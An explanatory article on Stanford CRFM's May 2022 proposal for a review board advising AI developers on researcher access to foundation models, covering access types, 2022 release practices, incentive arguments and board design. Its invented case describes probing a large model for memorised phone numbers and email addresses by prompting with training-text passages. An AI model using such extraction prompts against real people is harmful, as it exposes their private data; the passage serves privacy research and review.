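# Stanford's 2022 Proposal for a Foundation Models Review Board

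## Who could study large AI models in spring 2022

The foundation models review board was a proposed panel that would have advised AI developers on which outside researchers should get access to their models, and in what form. Four researchers at Stanford University outlined it on 17 May 2022 in a post on the website of the university's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). A researcher would have written a short proposal, the board would have made a recommendation, and the developer would have decided. The board could not have cleared or blocked a model.

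Companies owned most of the largest AI models, and outsiders could examine one only as far as its owner allowed. *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, by Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, therefore used "release" narrowly, to mean research access (giving outside researchers a model, its code or its data). It did not cover products for customers or trials on users. It treated public release, where anyone may take the model without applying, as the broadest of several levels of access.

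CRFM coined the term "foundation model", which was less than a year old by spring 2022. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) applied it to any model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many different tasks. The usual example was GPT-3, a text generator from OpenAI. Such training mostly needs no human labelling. The developer hides the next word of a passage, has the model guess it, adjusts the model according to its error, and repeats this across billions of words from websites and books. This produces a very long list of numbers called weights, or parameters, of which GPT-3 has 175 billion. Anyone who has the weights and the machines to load them can run and alter the model.

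The usual way to alter a model is fine-tuning, which continues its training on a smaller set of examples from one field, such as hospital notes, so that its weights shift to suit that field. A user can also steer a model like GPT-3 without changing its weights by giving it a prompt, which is a written instruction or a few worked examples. Either way, many applications end up depending on one model, and Bommasani and colleagues warned that all of them would inherit its defects. Researchers could not simply study a smaller model instead, because GPT-3's ability to pick up new tasks from a prompt came with size. Nobody had trained it to do this or expected it to, but it was more than a hundred times larger than its predecessor, GPT-2.

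### What each kind of access allows

An API (application programming interface) leaves the model on the developer's servers. OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) describes how the user sends in some text and gets a continuation back. That is enough for a researcher to test the model's behaviour, for example by sending ten thousand prompts and counting how many replies are false or abusive. The developer can watch the traffic, set rules and cut a user off, so Liang and colleagues classed the API as a form of structured access, meaning an arrangement in which people use a model while the developer keeps control over how.

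Researchers who use a model through an API cannot see what lies behind it, which can make their results hard to interpret. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *OPT*, compared GPT-3 with a model they had built at Meta to match it. Both models had to judge whether statements were racist or sexist. In one version of the test GPT-3 scored 0.354 and Meta's model 0.759, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Meta's model may have done better because its training data included so much unmoderated discussion from social media. Or, Zhang and colleagues speculated, the API may have added safety controls that the original GPT-3 lacked, in which case they were not testing the model they thought they were. They could not tell from outside which explanation was right. On a reading comprehension test, they could not reproduce OpenAI's published results through the API, and suspected a difference in method.

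With a model's weights, a researcher can follow what happens inside the model between prompt and answer, and can retrain it. Liang and colleagues gave inventing new fine-tuning methods as an example of work that an API does not support. A researcher with their own copy also knows that nobody will change the model during the study. In *GPT-NeoX-20B*, Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) cited seven works on the limits and ethics of language models, including research on how much training text a model memorises, and wrote that the public release of earlier models had made these works possible. They were defending their own public release, so they had reason to look for such examples.

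Researchers can also use a model's training data to study how much of its apparent skill is recall. Black and colleagues cite other researchers' finding that GPT-J, an earlier open model, did better on sums that appeared often in its training data, which suggests that some of its apparent skill was recall. They expected the same of GPT-3 but could not check, because OpenAI had not released the data.

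Someone with both the data and the code can also rebuild the model with one thing changed, such as leaving out a doubtful source, to see what difference it makes. In 2022 hardly any university could afford to do this at full size. Zhang and colleagues trained their largest model on 992 specialised chips, and hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts over two months. They published a day-by-day logbook of the run and noted that earlier papers had generally left out such details. Liang and colleagues concluded that a paper can in principle amount to a release if it gives enough detail for a rich organisation to copy the model, but that papers seldom do so in practice. They included computing power among the things a developer might share.

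Even running a model that had already been trained required powerful hardware. Black and colleagues' 20-billion-parameter model fit on two high-end graphics cards, while Meta said its 175-billion-parameter model required 16 data-centre chips.

A developer could also choose an arrangement in between, either hosting the weights on its own machines and letting researchers work on them there, or running an outsider's test itself and returning the results. The second option gives the developer the tightest oversight, but as Liang and colleagues noted, it is slow, and useless for research in which each step depends on the result of the last.

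### What developers offered in May 2022

Restricting access to AI models was fairly new. Bommasani and colleagues recalled that AI researchers had increasingly made it standard to publish their code and data during the 2010s, and saw foundation models as starting to reverse this. An early case was GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that the company feared uses such as fake news and email impersonation, so it released the smallest of four versions first and the largest nine months later. Meanwhile, four research institutions studied the model under agreement with OpenAI. This was a staged release, in which a developer widens access step by step, with time or tests between the steps, and it ended with GPT-2 available for anyone to download.

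When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the model's weights private and sold access through an API. Developers at first had to join a waiting list, which OpenAI (2021) removed on 18 November 2021 for those in supported countries. The company monitored use and prohibited users from knowingly generating hateful, violent, deceptive or sexual content, among other kinds. Researchers studying harms would want to provoke some of these outputs, and OpenAI said it worked with researchers on such questions.

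EleutherAI, a group of researchers who built models in their free time on donated computing, made the weights of Black and colleagues' GPT-NeoX-20B available to anyone from 9 February 2022, under a licence that permits commercial use (EleutherAI, 2022). It also made public the code, the training data, and copies of the model saved every 1,000 training steps, for anyone who wanted to study how the model's abilities had formed.

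Liang and colleagues named BigScience alongside EleutherAI as a champion of open release. BigScience was a collaboration of more than a thousand researchers, led by the AI company Hugging Face. In May 2022, however, it had not yet released its large model. BigScience (2022) had begun training the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM on a French public supercomputer on 11 March and expected training to take three to four months. Hugging Face's *Introducing The World's Largest Open Multilingual Language Model* (2022) dates the release to 12 July, eight weeks after the Stanford post. Anyone who accepted the licence's terms on responsible use could then download the model.

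Two weeks before the post, Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (3 May 2022) announced that versions of Meta's OPT model with up to 30 billion parameters were available for download, and promised one with 66 billion soon. Researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories could apply for access to the largest, OPT-175B, and those Meta accepted received the weights themselves. The licence ruled out commercial use. Zhang and colleagues wanted researchers to measure the model's limitations before anyone deployed it widely, and reported that it produced toxic text more readily than GPT-3. By 26 July, according to Meta AI's *Applications of Meta's OPT-175B* (2022), more than 4,500 individuals and institutions had asked for access and 668 entities had it.

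Microsoft ran a smaller scheme, the Turing Academic Program, which gave selected academics a private preview of its Turing language models. Liang and colleagues described this as API access, but the access seems to have been broader, since a Swiss team planned to continue training an existing model and a team in Washington planned to try fine-tuning. In *Tapping into Large Language Models with Microsoft's Turing Academic Program*, Horvitz and Tiwary count six universities in the first round, which began in 2021, and seven in the second, which included larger models with up to 530 billion parameters.

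Google and DeepMind, a separate laboratory under the same parent company, had published only papers about their largest models, according to Liang and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues, writing the same month, also listed Google's PaLM and DeepMind's Gopher among the models that outsiders could not obtain. DeepMind's *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reports Gopher's scores on well over a hundred tasks, including 40.2 on a set of questions about moral scenarios where human experts reach 85, but outsiders could not test whether different wording would have raised that score.

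| Developer | Model | Parameters | What an outsider could get in mid-May 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | GPT-NeoX-20B | 20 billion | Weights, code and training data, for anyone |
| BigScience | BLOOM | 176 billion | No finished model yet; open release followed in July |
| Meta | OPT, smaller versions | up to 30 billion (66 billion promised) | Weights and code, for anyone, non-commercial use |
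| Meta | OPT-175B | 175 billion | Weights on application, non-commercial research |
| OpenAI | GPT-3 | 175 billion | API, for anyone in a supported country |
| Microsoft | Turing models | up to 530 billion in the second round | Preview for selected academic teams |
| Google | PaLM | over 500 billion | Paper |
| DeepMind | Gopher | 280 billion | Paper |

Liang and colleagues grouped EleutherAI, Meta and BigScience as developers that embraced "broadly open release". That fairly describes their attitudes, but what researchers could get from them in May 2022 differed considerably. When Meta announced OPT, the largest version anyone could download was about a sixth the size of GPT-3. To get the weights of a model as big as GPT-3, a researcher had to apply to Meta and wait for an answer.

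### The Stanford centre and its 2021 report

CRFM grew out of an informal group of Stanford students, faculty and researchers that began meeting in March 2021. According to Bommasani and Liang's *Reflections on Foundation Models*, by that autumn it had become a centre within the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI, held a public workshop and published *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, the work of more than a hundred people. Some researchers in AI ethics objected to the launch.

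The 2022 proposal had four authors, all of whom had contributed to that report. Percy Liang, a computer scientist, directed the centre, and Rishi Bommasani was a doctoral student in the same field. Kathleen Creel is a philosopher of science and technology. Rob Reich is a political theorist, which may explain why the post ends with a discussion of what democracy means. The group had ties to the companies. Zhang and colleagues thanked Liang and Bommasani for discussions of responsible release, and the four Stanford authors thanked Susan Zhang of Meta, among others, for comments. Stanford was also one of the universities in the second round of Microsoft's programme. The four were among the researchers who would benefit from wider access.

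Much of the 2022 proposal had a precedent in the 2021 report, where Bommasani and colleagues observed that the field had not agreed even on when a model is safe to release. They did not expect the law to settle this quickly. Decades had passed between the Tuskegee experiments, in which American researchers left men with syphilis untreated, and the rules that now protect human subjects. They argued that society depends on professional norms until the law catches up, and that universities could help establish those norms by auditing existing models, building their own and setting up ethics review boards. They also gave a reason to doubt that encouragement is enough. Hugging Face invited people to document the biases and social effects of the models and datasets they uploaded but did not require it, and few filled in the forms.

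A few paragraphs later, Bommasani and colleagues described a closer forerunner of the review board. They wrote that a developer that chooses its own early testers invites accusations of favouritism, and that the testers may fear losing access if they publish something unflattering. They proposed that a neutral "staged release board" or federal auditors ensure that a wide range of people got access. A third party would then have decided who received early access, whereas the 2022 proposal left that decision with the developer.

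## The Stanford authors' case for deciding release together

Liang and colleagues objected to each developer setting its release policy alone, though they did not expect developers to agree on a single policy. They gave two reasons for their objection.

One reason to decide release together is that a single developer can harm people who have never dealt with it by releasing a powerful and unsafe model, however careful its rivals have been. Liang and colleagues did not claim that GPT-3 or its contemporaries were this dangerous, and they allowed that the risks of the models of 2022 might not justify limits on fairly open release. But they recommended caution because models were improving so fast that nobody could say what the next ones would be able to do.

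The other reason to decide together is to avoid repeating mistakes. Developers did not know how severe the risks were, and when one developer keeps its findings to itself, others have to rediscover the same harms. For example, if one company finds that its model invents doses when people ask about medicines and tells nobody, another may release a model with the same fault and learn about it from a patient.

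### Why a careful company might still cut corners

Liang and colleagues also made an argument about incentives, taken from Askell, Brundage and Hadfield's *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). The three, all then at OpenAI, considered companies that would prefer to develop AI carefully but are racing each other. If one company speeds up by spending less on testing, its rivals' chances fall, so they cut their own testing to keep up. The companies end in roughly the positions they would have held anyway, but with riskier systems. This is a collective action problem because all of them would be better off if none cut testing, yet each expects to gain by doing so.

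Askell and colleagues set this out as a comparison of expected payoffs. Let p be the probability, in one company's estimate, that its rival will develop responsibly. The company's payoff is a if both do so, b if only it does, c if only the rival does, and d if neither does. Responsible development pays when

p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d

Suppose, for illustration, that a = 3, b = 0, c = 4 and d = 1. The left side is then 3p and the right side is 3p + 1, so a company does better by cutting corners however much it trusts its rival. Now suppose that fines or lost customers reduce c to 2. The right side becomes p + 1, so the company does better by acting responsibly once p is above one half, and greater trust can change its decision.

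Cooperation is more likely when companies deal with each other repeatedly, as real ones do, because a company that cheats can expect its rivals to stop cooperating. Askell and colleagues therefore thought their one-round version erred towards pessimism. They also assumed that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, but acknowledged that in AI it may not.

Liang and colleagues concluded that more collaboration and transparency could counter the underinvestment. Askell and colleagues had similarly expected openness to raise trust and reduce the temptation to cheat, since a company's reputation can suffer only for conduct that others can see.

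### Letting researchers in without letting misuse out

Liang and colleagues argued that no organisation can foresee everything that might go wrong with a foundation model, because people can adapt it to so many tasks. They wanted these models examined by outside researchers from many disciplines, cultures and language communities, who would notice different faults. A broad release makes this easier, but it also makes it easier for somebody to deploy the model without safeguards, deliberately or carelessly. Liang and colleagues thought this could happen even when a developer released a model only to researchers.

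Releasing everything helps people understand the risks in the long run, but it leaves a developer with less control over immediate risks than releasing nothing. Liang and colleagues did not think anyone could fully resolve this tension, but they thought developers had many more options than "open" and "closed". They organised those options under four questions.

**What to release.** Direct assets, such as weights and API access, let people use an existing model. Indirect assets, such as papers, code, training data and computing power, help people understand how a developer built a model, or build a new one. Somebody with a direct asset may be able to deploy the model at once, even if the terms of use forbid it, while somebody with only a paper would first need a lot of money and skill. OpenAI later let people use GPT-4, but its technical report gave no details of the model's size, hardware,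 training data or training method. The report cited competition as well as safety as reasons, as Stanford HAI's *AI Spring?* pointed out. A laboratory may also receive weights that it cannot afford to run, and *Beyond Release* (2025) later discussed this gap between releasing a system and people having access to it.

Liang and colleagues described three rings of recipients for a model: colleagues the developer already trusts, people who apply after a public call and are approved, and the general public. The developer knows the most about people in the inner ring, but the outer ring is the most varied. The four institutions that studied GPT-2 under agreement with OpenAI were in the inner ring, researchers who applied to Meta for OPT-175B were in the middle ring, and anyone who downloaded GPT-NeoX-20B was in the outer ring. The review board would have worked in the middle ring, where a developer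 does not know the applicants but can still find out who they are and what they intend.

Liang and colleagues favoured releasing models in stages. Each stage gives more people access or releases more assets, and begins only once certain conditions hold. For example, a developer might give approved researchers API access for six months of study, then publish the weights only if the model passed a safety test. The timing also depends on outside circumstances, such as which other models people can already get.

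Liang and colleagues recommended reviewing models before release, but nobody had agreed on the standard a model should meet. Liang discussed the proposal with the Stanford linguist Chris Potts in a June 2022 episode of the CS224U Podcast. He said that other industries routinely keep a product off the market until it meets safety standards, and that large language models had no equivalent. His centre was preparing a broad set of tests, but he did not offer them as a basis for approving models. A good score would not certify a model, and how a developer used the results in deciding on release would depend on its plans for the model.

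A model needs maintenance after release, much as software does. Researchers should be able to report its failures publicly, and the developer should tell users when it changes or withdraws the model. Such notices might have spared Meta's researchers from guessing whether OpenAI had added safety controls to the GPT-3 they were testing. They would help less with a model whose weights are already public, because the developer can announce a corrected version but cannot recall the old copies. AI as Normal Technology's *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* calls the open release of weights irreversible for this reason.

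Public reporting also has a drawback, because a description of how to make a model misbehave shows others how to do it. On the podcast, Liang said he preferred security researchers' practice of telling the company about a weakness first and publishing if the company fails to act. The proposal did not specify such a delay.

### Democracy as a way of deciding

Meta had presented OPT as a way of democratising access to language models. Liang and colleagues valued openness too, but they understood democracy as people governing together through fair procedures that aim at better results. By that standard, a company that decides alone to post its model's weights online for everyone has not acted democratically, whereas a group may have done so even if it jointly decides to withhold a model.

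The Stanford authors supported deciding release together by arguing that nobody could predict what foundation models would be like in five years, or whether a company that was careful in 2022 would stay careful. They concluded that people could not choose a release policy by its expected results alone, and needed a procedure that would still work after the models and the companies had changed.

Liang made the same point on the podcast. He said the problem was "the lack of legitimacy" when each organisation decides by itself about something that affects everyone, and not necessarily any individual decision. He compared this to climate change, where he thought nobody could properly decide alone because everybody shares the same space. He also hoped companies would commit to safety targets, as countries pledge to reach a certain level of carbon emissions by a certain date.

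The comparison with emissions supports the claim that the people affected deserve a say, but it is a weaker guide to preventing harm. A country that cuts its emissions reduces warming a little even if its neighbours do nothing. But if nine developers hold back a dangerous model and a tenth publishes an equivalent, the nine have achieved very little.

The proposed board would also have fallen somewhat short of this account of democracy. Outsiders would have shared in the deliberation, but the developer would have made the final decision. The authors wanted members from universities, industry and civil society, but the public would not have elected them. Perhaps this is why they described the board more modestly than their definition of democracy would suggest, as an attempt to take collective decision-making seriously.

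### Reich on the missing professional norms

Reich had been making a related case that spring. *Accountable AI, Foundation Models, and Embodied AI* (Basu, 2022) reports that he told AI researchers at a Stanford conference that their field lacked a "dense institutional footprint of professional norms and ethics". Biomedical researchers had the Hippocratic Oath, professional licences and review boards for any study of human subjects, while computer science, a field only since the 1950s and 1960s, had little comparable. *How AI Is Being Transformed by ‘Foundation Models’* (Orrell, 2022) reports that Reich considered government regulation premature because nobody had yet done the ethical thinking it would require. It would also arrive late, so developers would have to police themselves in the meantime.

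Reich's model was the way scientists had handled CRISPR, a tool for editing genes. Jennifer Doudna, one of its inventors, helped bring together scientists, who adopted a moratorium on editing human embryos, eggs and sperm. Journals agreed not to publish work by anyone who broke it, and scientific bodies promised to keep offenders out of their conferences. When the Chinese scientist He Jiankui produced genetically altered babies anyway, other scientists shunned him, and he lost his job and went to prison. In an interview that June (Stanford HAI, *Rob Reich*, 2022), Reich asked whether anyone could name an AI scientist whose model had made them an outcast. He suspected that even a model claiming to predict criminality from a photograph of a face would not hurt its maker's career. He gave the review board as an example of how the field might act before a scandal forced it to.

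The CRISPR moratorium shows that a profession can create a norm quickly without a law, but it is a less certain precedent for the release of AI models. The moratorium set a limit that anybody could recognise, whereas Liang and colleagues wanted reviewers to weigh each request on its own facts. Its penalties also suited academics, who depend on journals and conferences in a way that a company selling a product does not. The moratorium also did not stop He Jiankui. His colleagues punished him after the babies had been born, and his prison sentence came from a government.

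Besides professional norms, Reich called in the interview for outside auditors and existing regulators to examine AI tools. He thought AI research might also need an equivalent of the review boards for human subjects, which, unlike the Stanford board, can block a study. By 2025 he had spent most of a year at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested new models with the companies' consent. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, Reich (2025) still described AI as an immature discipline and argued that laws and professional norms depend on each other. For example, a government can require watermarks on AI-generated material, but the law will have no effect until experts have worked out a technical standard for them.

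### Whether these reasons lead to this board

The danger that one developer acting alone could release a harmful model is a reason to cover every developer able to cause serious harm. The board would have covered only developers that chose to join, and only when a researcher applied to them for access. Nobody needed to apply for access to EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B, for example, so the board would have had no request to review even if EleutherAI had been a member. Potts's summary of the podcast, Stanford HAI's *Percy Liang on the Center for Research on Foundation Models* (2022), described the proposal as concerning "institutional or community review" of releases. A body that reviewed releases in general would have addressed this danger more directly than one that reviewed researchers' requests.

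Liang and colleagues expected norms to emerge gradually from many particular decisions, which are easier to reason about than release in the abstract. These norms might eventually influence developers who had never joined, but only through the board's reputation, and a developer who did not care about that reputation could continue as before.

Repeated mistakes are a better reason for a board, though not for this one in particular. Developers could also share what they learn through a register of incidents or a regular meeting, neither of which would require giving anyone else control over access. The board's advantage would have been that it worked on real cases. Applicants were to link any similar proposals they had sent to other developers, so that reviewers could coordinate. However, Liang acknowledged on the podcast that companies know far more than academics about the harms their models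 cause, and the proposed procedure would not have required companies to share that knowledge.

The collective-action argument has even less to do with the board's work. Askell and colleagues were concerned with how much companies spend on making their systems safe. A company could have accepted every recommendation about research access and still cut its testing to beat a rival. Outside researchers might have exposed the results and made carelessness less rewarding, which would lower c in the payoff comparison, but it is uncertain whether this would have been enough to deter companies. Askell and colleagues contrast industry self-regulation among American nuclear power operators with that among American chemical companies. The nuclear scheme has the better reputation, and they suggest that this may be because a government regulator monitors it and can impose sanctions. They also warn that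 joint research between competitors has to comply with antitrust law, which Liang and colleagues did not discuss.

Coordinating release could leave outside researchers with less to study, a drawback the proposal hardly mentions. In the spring of 2022, outsiders could study large models in depth mainly because a few developers had decided on their own to release weights while others kept theirs private. A common norm might have been more cautious than those developers were, depending largely on whose view of the risks it reflected.

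The strongest argument for the board is that access to a model allows both research and misuse. When an outsider asks a developer for a model's weights, somebody has to judge whether the research is worth the risk and whether the applicant can manage that risk. The developer may be tempted to turn away its critics, and academics may be too generous to other academics, so it makes sense for both to review the application. This argument holds even if no developer ever releases a model recklessly or repeats another's mistake.

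## How the review board would have worked

The review board would have reviewed requests from researchers, not approved AI models before they went on sale. A developer would have sent it only a call for proposals, not a model to examine. The call would have described the models on offer and the research the developer considered most urgent.

The trials on users that Liang and colleagues left outside the scheme included AI Test Kitchen, through which Google was inviting people to experiment with its chatbot model LaMDA. Google could have joined the board and still opened such a trial, or put LaMDA into its search engine, without consulting the board.

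### From the call for proposals to the decision

The developer would have started the process by publishing a call for research proposals. Liang and colleagues suggested as a template the Microsoft Turing Academic Program, in which Microsoft asked for research on how its language models behave across many tasks, on unintended harms, and on tools for reducing those harms.

The wording of the call largely determines what the board sees. If a developer leaves its newest model out of the call, researchers have no reason to apply for it. Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, warn that a developer that controls the scope of outside scrutiny can put important questions off limits. The Stanford authors gave the board no part in writing the call and did not say whether a researcher could propose work outside the developer's priorities.

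A researcher would then have submitted a proposal of two or three pages explaining the study's goals, why they mattered and what a successful result would teach. Results from smaller models would have strengthened the case. Some teams might have finished their study and wanted only to repeat the test on a more powerful model. The proposal would also have needed an ethics statement on the harm the research might do and how the team would limit it, as well as links to any related applications to other developers.

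The researcher would also have had to name the type of access the work needed and give a budget for computing, so that reviewers could ask whether less would do. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, reviewed published safety research and interviewed researchers, and found that needs differ greatly between fields. Prompts and answers are enough for many tests of a model's abilities, but often not for interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from the calculations inside it. They also found that researchers drop some projects because they do not expect to get a suitable model, so a board that counted applications would have underestimated demand.

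The board's chairs would have assigned each proposal to at least three members, one of them from the developer. Reviewers would have judged its scientific merit, its importance and the strength of its ethics statement. Liang and colleagues admitted that importance is subjective, and suggested that work on safety and bias might take priority. Reviewers could have questioned the researcher during the review, as some machine learning conferences allow. They could also have negotiated the type of access with the researcher, who could have revised the proposal to match.

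None of these criteria directly concerns the applicant. When Meta AI screened requests for OPT-175B that summer, it prioritized people who linked to earlier publications, wrote from a university or industry lab email address, and described their plans in detail. A doctoral student with a good idea and no publications might have done better with the Stanford board. But reviewers considering a request for weights also need to know whether the applicant can keep a copy secure, and the board would have had to judge this mainly from the applicant's plan for managing risks.

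The chairs would have summarised the reviews and recommended that the developer approve, reject or defer the proposal. The developer would then have made the final decision, with the same three options. It could have ignored the recommendation, but the wider community would have been able to see this. Liang and colleagues expected that discussion would sometimes bring out new information and change a developer's mind. If the developer had approved the proposal, it would have released the agreed assets to the researcher.

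The developer would have written the call for proposals, supplied one of the reviewers, made the decision and handed over the model. The other members could have questioned the decision and disagreed with it publicly, but they could not have given a researcher access to anything themselves.

Liang and colleagues took much of this from existing forms of review, including one at their own university. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe Stanford's Ethics and Society Review, which examined 41 applications for AI research grants in its first year. Each application went to at least two panel members, one from a field close to the research and one with a different perspective, who scored their concern from 1 to 5. The whole panel met to discuss the hardest cases. The funding programme made the final decision, as developers would have under the 2022 proposal, but it released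 no money until the researchers had completed the review. Of the researchers who responded to a survey, 58% said the process had influenced their project's design.

The Stanford funder first chose the research it wanted to support, and the ethics panel then looked for risks to society. The foundation models board would instead have judged scientific merit and ethics together, so its reviewers might have had to decide whether an excellent study justified accepting a somewhat weak plan for preventing harm.

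### An invented case: personal data in a 175-billion-parameter model

Suppose a developer has a language model with 175 billion parameters and publishes a call for research proposals that lists privacy among its priorities. A university team asks for the model's weights to find out how much personal information, such as phone numbers and home addresses, the model has memorised from its training text.

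The team starts from a definition in Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. They call a string of text *s* extractable with *k* tokens of context if three things are true, where a token is a word or a piece of one:

- the training data contains some passage *p*, exactly *k* tokens long, followed immediately by *s*;
- a researcher gives the model *p* as its prompt;
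- the model, choosing the most likely token at every step, continues with exactly *s*.

For example, if the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes the first four words with that number, the number is extractable with four words of context.

Carlini and colleagues applied this test mainly to a family of open models with between 125 million and 6 billion parameters. The share of test passages that a model could complete word for word rose by 19 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size. Longer prompts also raised the share. The largest model completed 33% of the passages when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450. These shares are high partly because the researchers chose many passages that appear repeatedly in the training data.

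The invented team's model has 175 billion parameters, about 29 times as many as the biggest of these, which has 6 billion. If the trend continued, that would add roughly 28 percentage points, but it may not hold at that size. Carlini and colleagues found that the results were more complicated when they compared different families of models. This uncertainty gives the team a good answer to the question of what the board would learn from the study.

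For preliminary results, the team repeats the test on a small open model. It adds a second experiment from *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?* (2022), in which researchers asked a model to complete phrases such as "the email address of [person's name] is". This is closer to what a stranger might try, because strangers do not usually have the original passage.

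In a three-page proposal, the team asks for the weights and two weeks on 16 data-centre chips. It warns in its ethics statement that the study will reveal real people's details and may teach others how to extract them. It promises to publish only totals, delete the details afterwards and warn the developer before publication. It also links to the same proposal at a second developer.

The chairs choose three reviewers: a privacy engineer employed by the developer, a computer scientist from another university, and a lawyer from a civil liberties group. The lawyer points out that if the model can recite people's phone numbers, anyone with a copy of its weights has those numbers too, and the university would be storing them. The engineer adds that the developer could not get a stolen copy back. The computer scientist asks which of the experiments require the team to have its own copy.

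The team replies that counting extractable passages requires only prompts and answers, but that the developer's ordinary API is not enough. The team needs to send long prompts taken from the training data and see the model's answers before any filter removes personal details. Carlini and colleagues suggested that companies could make extraction harder by limiting prompt length. Such a limit would protect the public but also hide much of the memorisation that the team wants to measure. The team also hopes to find where in the model a memorised phone number is stored, which requires looking at the model's internal calculations.

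The reviewers suggest hosted access, in which the weights stay on the developer's machines and the team can run its own code there, inspect the model's internal calculations and search the training data. The team may take away totals and redacted examples, but not personal details or a copy of the model.

The team can do all its experiments this way, but it now depends on the developer, which can watch every query and could alter the model partway through the study. It therefore asks the developer to keep one version unchanged for six months and to let the team publish without permission. The reviewers agree, the team revises its proposal, and the chairs recommend approval.

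The developer could accept the proposal and set up the accounts, defer it because it has no suitable system for hosting outsiders, or reject it because it does not want anyone to search its training data. If it deferred or rejected the proposal, people outside would learn that it had departed from the recommendation, but not necessarily why, because Liang and colleagues did not require a developer to give reasons. Meanwhile, the second developer's reviewers could consult the first review and offer the same terms.

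### Who would have sat on the board, and why

Liang and colleagues wanted a board that was knowledgeable, representative and legitimate. Together, its members would understand what foundation models can do and how technology affects society. They would come from universities, companies and civil society, and from a range of institutions and demographic groups.

The board would not be legitimate if developers dominated it, because the public would have good reason to distrust it. Liang and colleagues still wanted developers to take part, because a board without them might achieve less and could become "untethered to reality". They called for a pragmatic balance but gave no proportions.

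Even if academics and campaigners had made up a large majority of the board, AI companies could have supplied every reviewer of a proposal. If a proposal had three reviewers, the developer would have supplied one, and the chairs could have chosen two people who worked for other AI companies. A rule about the make-up of each group of reviewers would have prevented this, but Stanford's plan did not include one.

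Joining would have been voluntary for developers, so the proposal set out what each party would gain. A developer would get advice it could trust and an organised way to ask outside researchers for help, and it would no longer have to work out release standards alone. Researchers would have one place to apply for models and would get advice on using them responsibly. They would also learn about the problems companies encounter in practice, which often differ from the ones academics study. The public would benefit from wider supervised access and greater openness.

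Liang and colleagues wrote that board members also needed strong incentives, but did not suggest any. Academics commonly review papers for free, partly because they need others to review theirs. A civil liberties lawyer doesn't get that benefit, and might have to do the work during hours paid for by an employer. Without some payment, the board could have had the most trouble keeping members meant to represent people outside universities and companies.

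### Openness, and norms that grow from single decisions

Liang and colleagues recommended that the board work openly unless it had compelling reasons for confidentiality. They let the board decide whether to publish proposals, reviews and decisions, and whether researchers and reviewers should know each other's names.

Under Stanford's proposal, everyone would have been able to see when a developer departed from the board's advice, so the board would have had to publish at least its recommendation and the developer's decision. It is harder to decide what else to publish. Applicants whose proposal is published before they do the work may lose the idea to a faster group, and a proposal about extracting personal data may help somebody who wants to extract it. Hiding applicants' names could make the reviews fairer, but reviewers can hardly judge whether a laboratory will keep a model's weights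 safe without knowing which laboratory it is.

Openness would also have been necessary for the board's larger purpose. Liang and colleagues expected norms for the whole field to develop from the board's decisions, even though each decision would concern only one researcher, purpose, model and form of access at a particular time.

The invented case suggests how researchers and developers might come to know what to expect without a written rule. If the board recommended hosted access for the first memorisation study and then for four more, the next team would probably ask for it from the start. Developers might build the necessary systems in advance and mention them in their calls for proposals. After a while, a developer that offered only its ordinary API for such work would have to explain why.

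This depends on people being able to find out the reasons for the board's decisions. A later applicant could not learn from a list of approvals and refusals whether the problem was the personal data, the university's poor security or the stage the model had reached. The board could have shared its reasons by publishing the chairs' summaries.

The board's decisions would also have gone out of date quickly. In May 2022, it might have recommended hosted access to a 175-billion-parameter model partly because outsiders could not freely download one that large. By mid-July, anyone who accepted BLOOM's licence could do so. The board would have needed a way to tell applicants which of its earlier reasons still applied.

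Institutions outside the board would also need to adopt its norms. In their 2021 report, Bommasani and colleagues wrote that norms for foundation models would have to become part of how funders award grants, conferences accept papers and websites host models. For example, a conference might ask authors who had studied personal data in a model what kind of access they had used. The 2022 proposal did not connect the board's decisions to any of these institutions.

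### How many reviews the board would have had to write

Liang and colleagues did not estimate the workload. Suppose the board received 500 proposals a year and assigned three reviewers to each, the minimum. Developers would write 500 of the 1,500 reviews, because one reviewer of every proposal comes from the developer. If the board had 30 other members, each would write about 33 of the remaining 1,000. At three hours per review, including the questions and answers, each member would spend about 100 hours a year reviewing.

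That is a heavy load compared with the ethics review at NeurIPS 2021, a large machine learning conference, which Liang had helped to run. Bengio, Raji and colleagues report in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* that the conference recruited 105 ethics reviewers. Other reviewers flagged 265 papers, each of which was to have two ethics reviews, and the average ethics reviewer had four or five papers. To limit each member to five proposals, the Stanford board would have needed 200 members besides those from developers. However, its proposals would have been much shorter than conference papers, and it could have spread the work over a year.

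The number of proposals is the most uncertain part of the estimate. Microsoft's Turing programme had five projects in its first phase and nine in its second, according to Horvitz and Tiwary. Microsoft's *AI 'for all'* describes a later scheme that gave academics access to foundation models for 200 projects in 15 countries. Meta received more than 4,500 requests for OPT-175B in twelve weeks, though many of the people who made them might not have written a three-page proposal. The table applies the same assumptions to these numbers.

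| Number of proposals | Total reviews | Reviews by developers | Reviews by each of 30 other members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (second phase of the Turing programme) | 27 | 9 | fewer than 1 |
| 200 (Microsoft's later scheme) | 600 | 200 | about 13 |
| 500 (illustration) | 1,500 | 500 | about 33 |
| 4,500 (requests to Meta in twelve weeks) | 13,500 | 4,500 | 300 |

The two Microsoft figures count projects that the company accepted, so the number of applications was probably higher.

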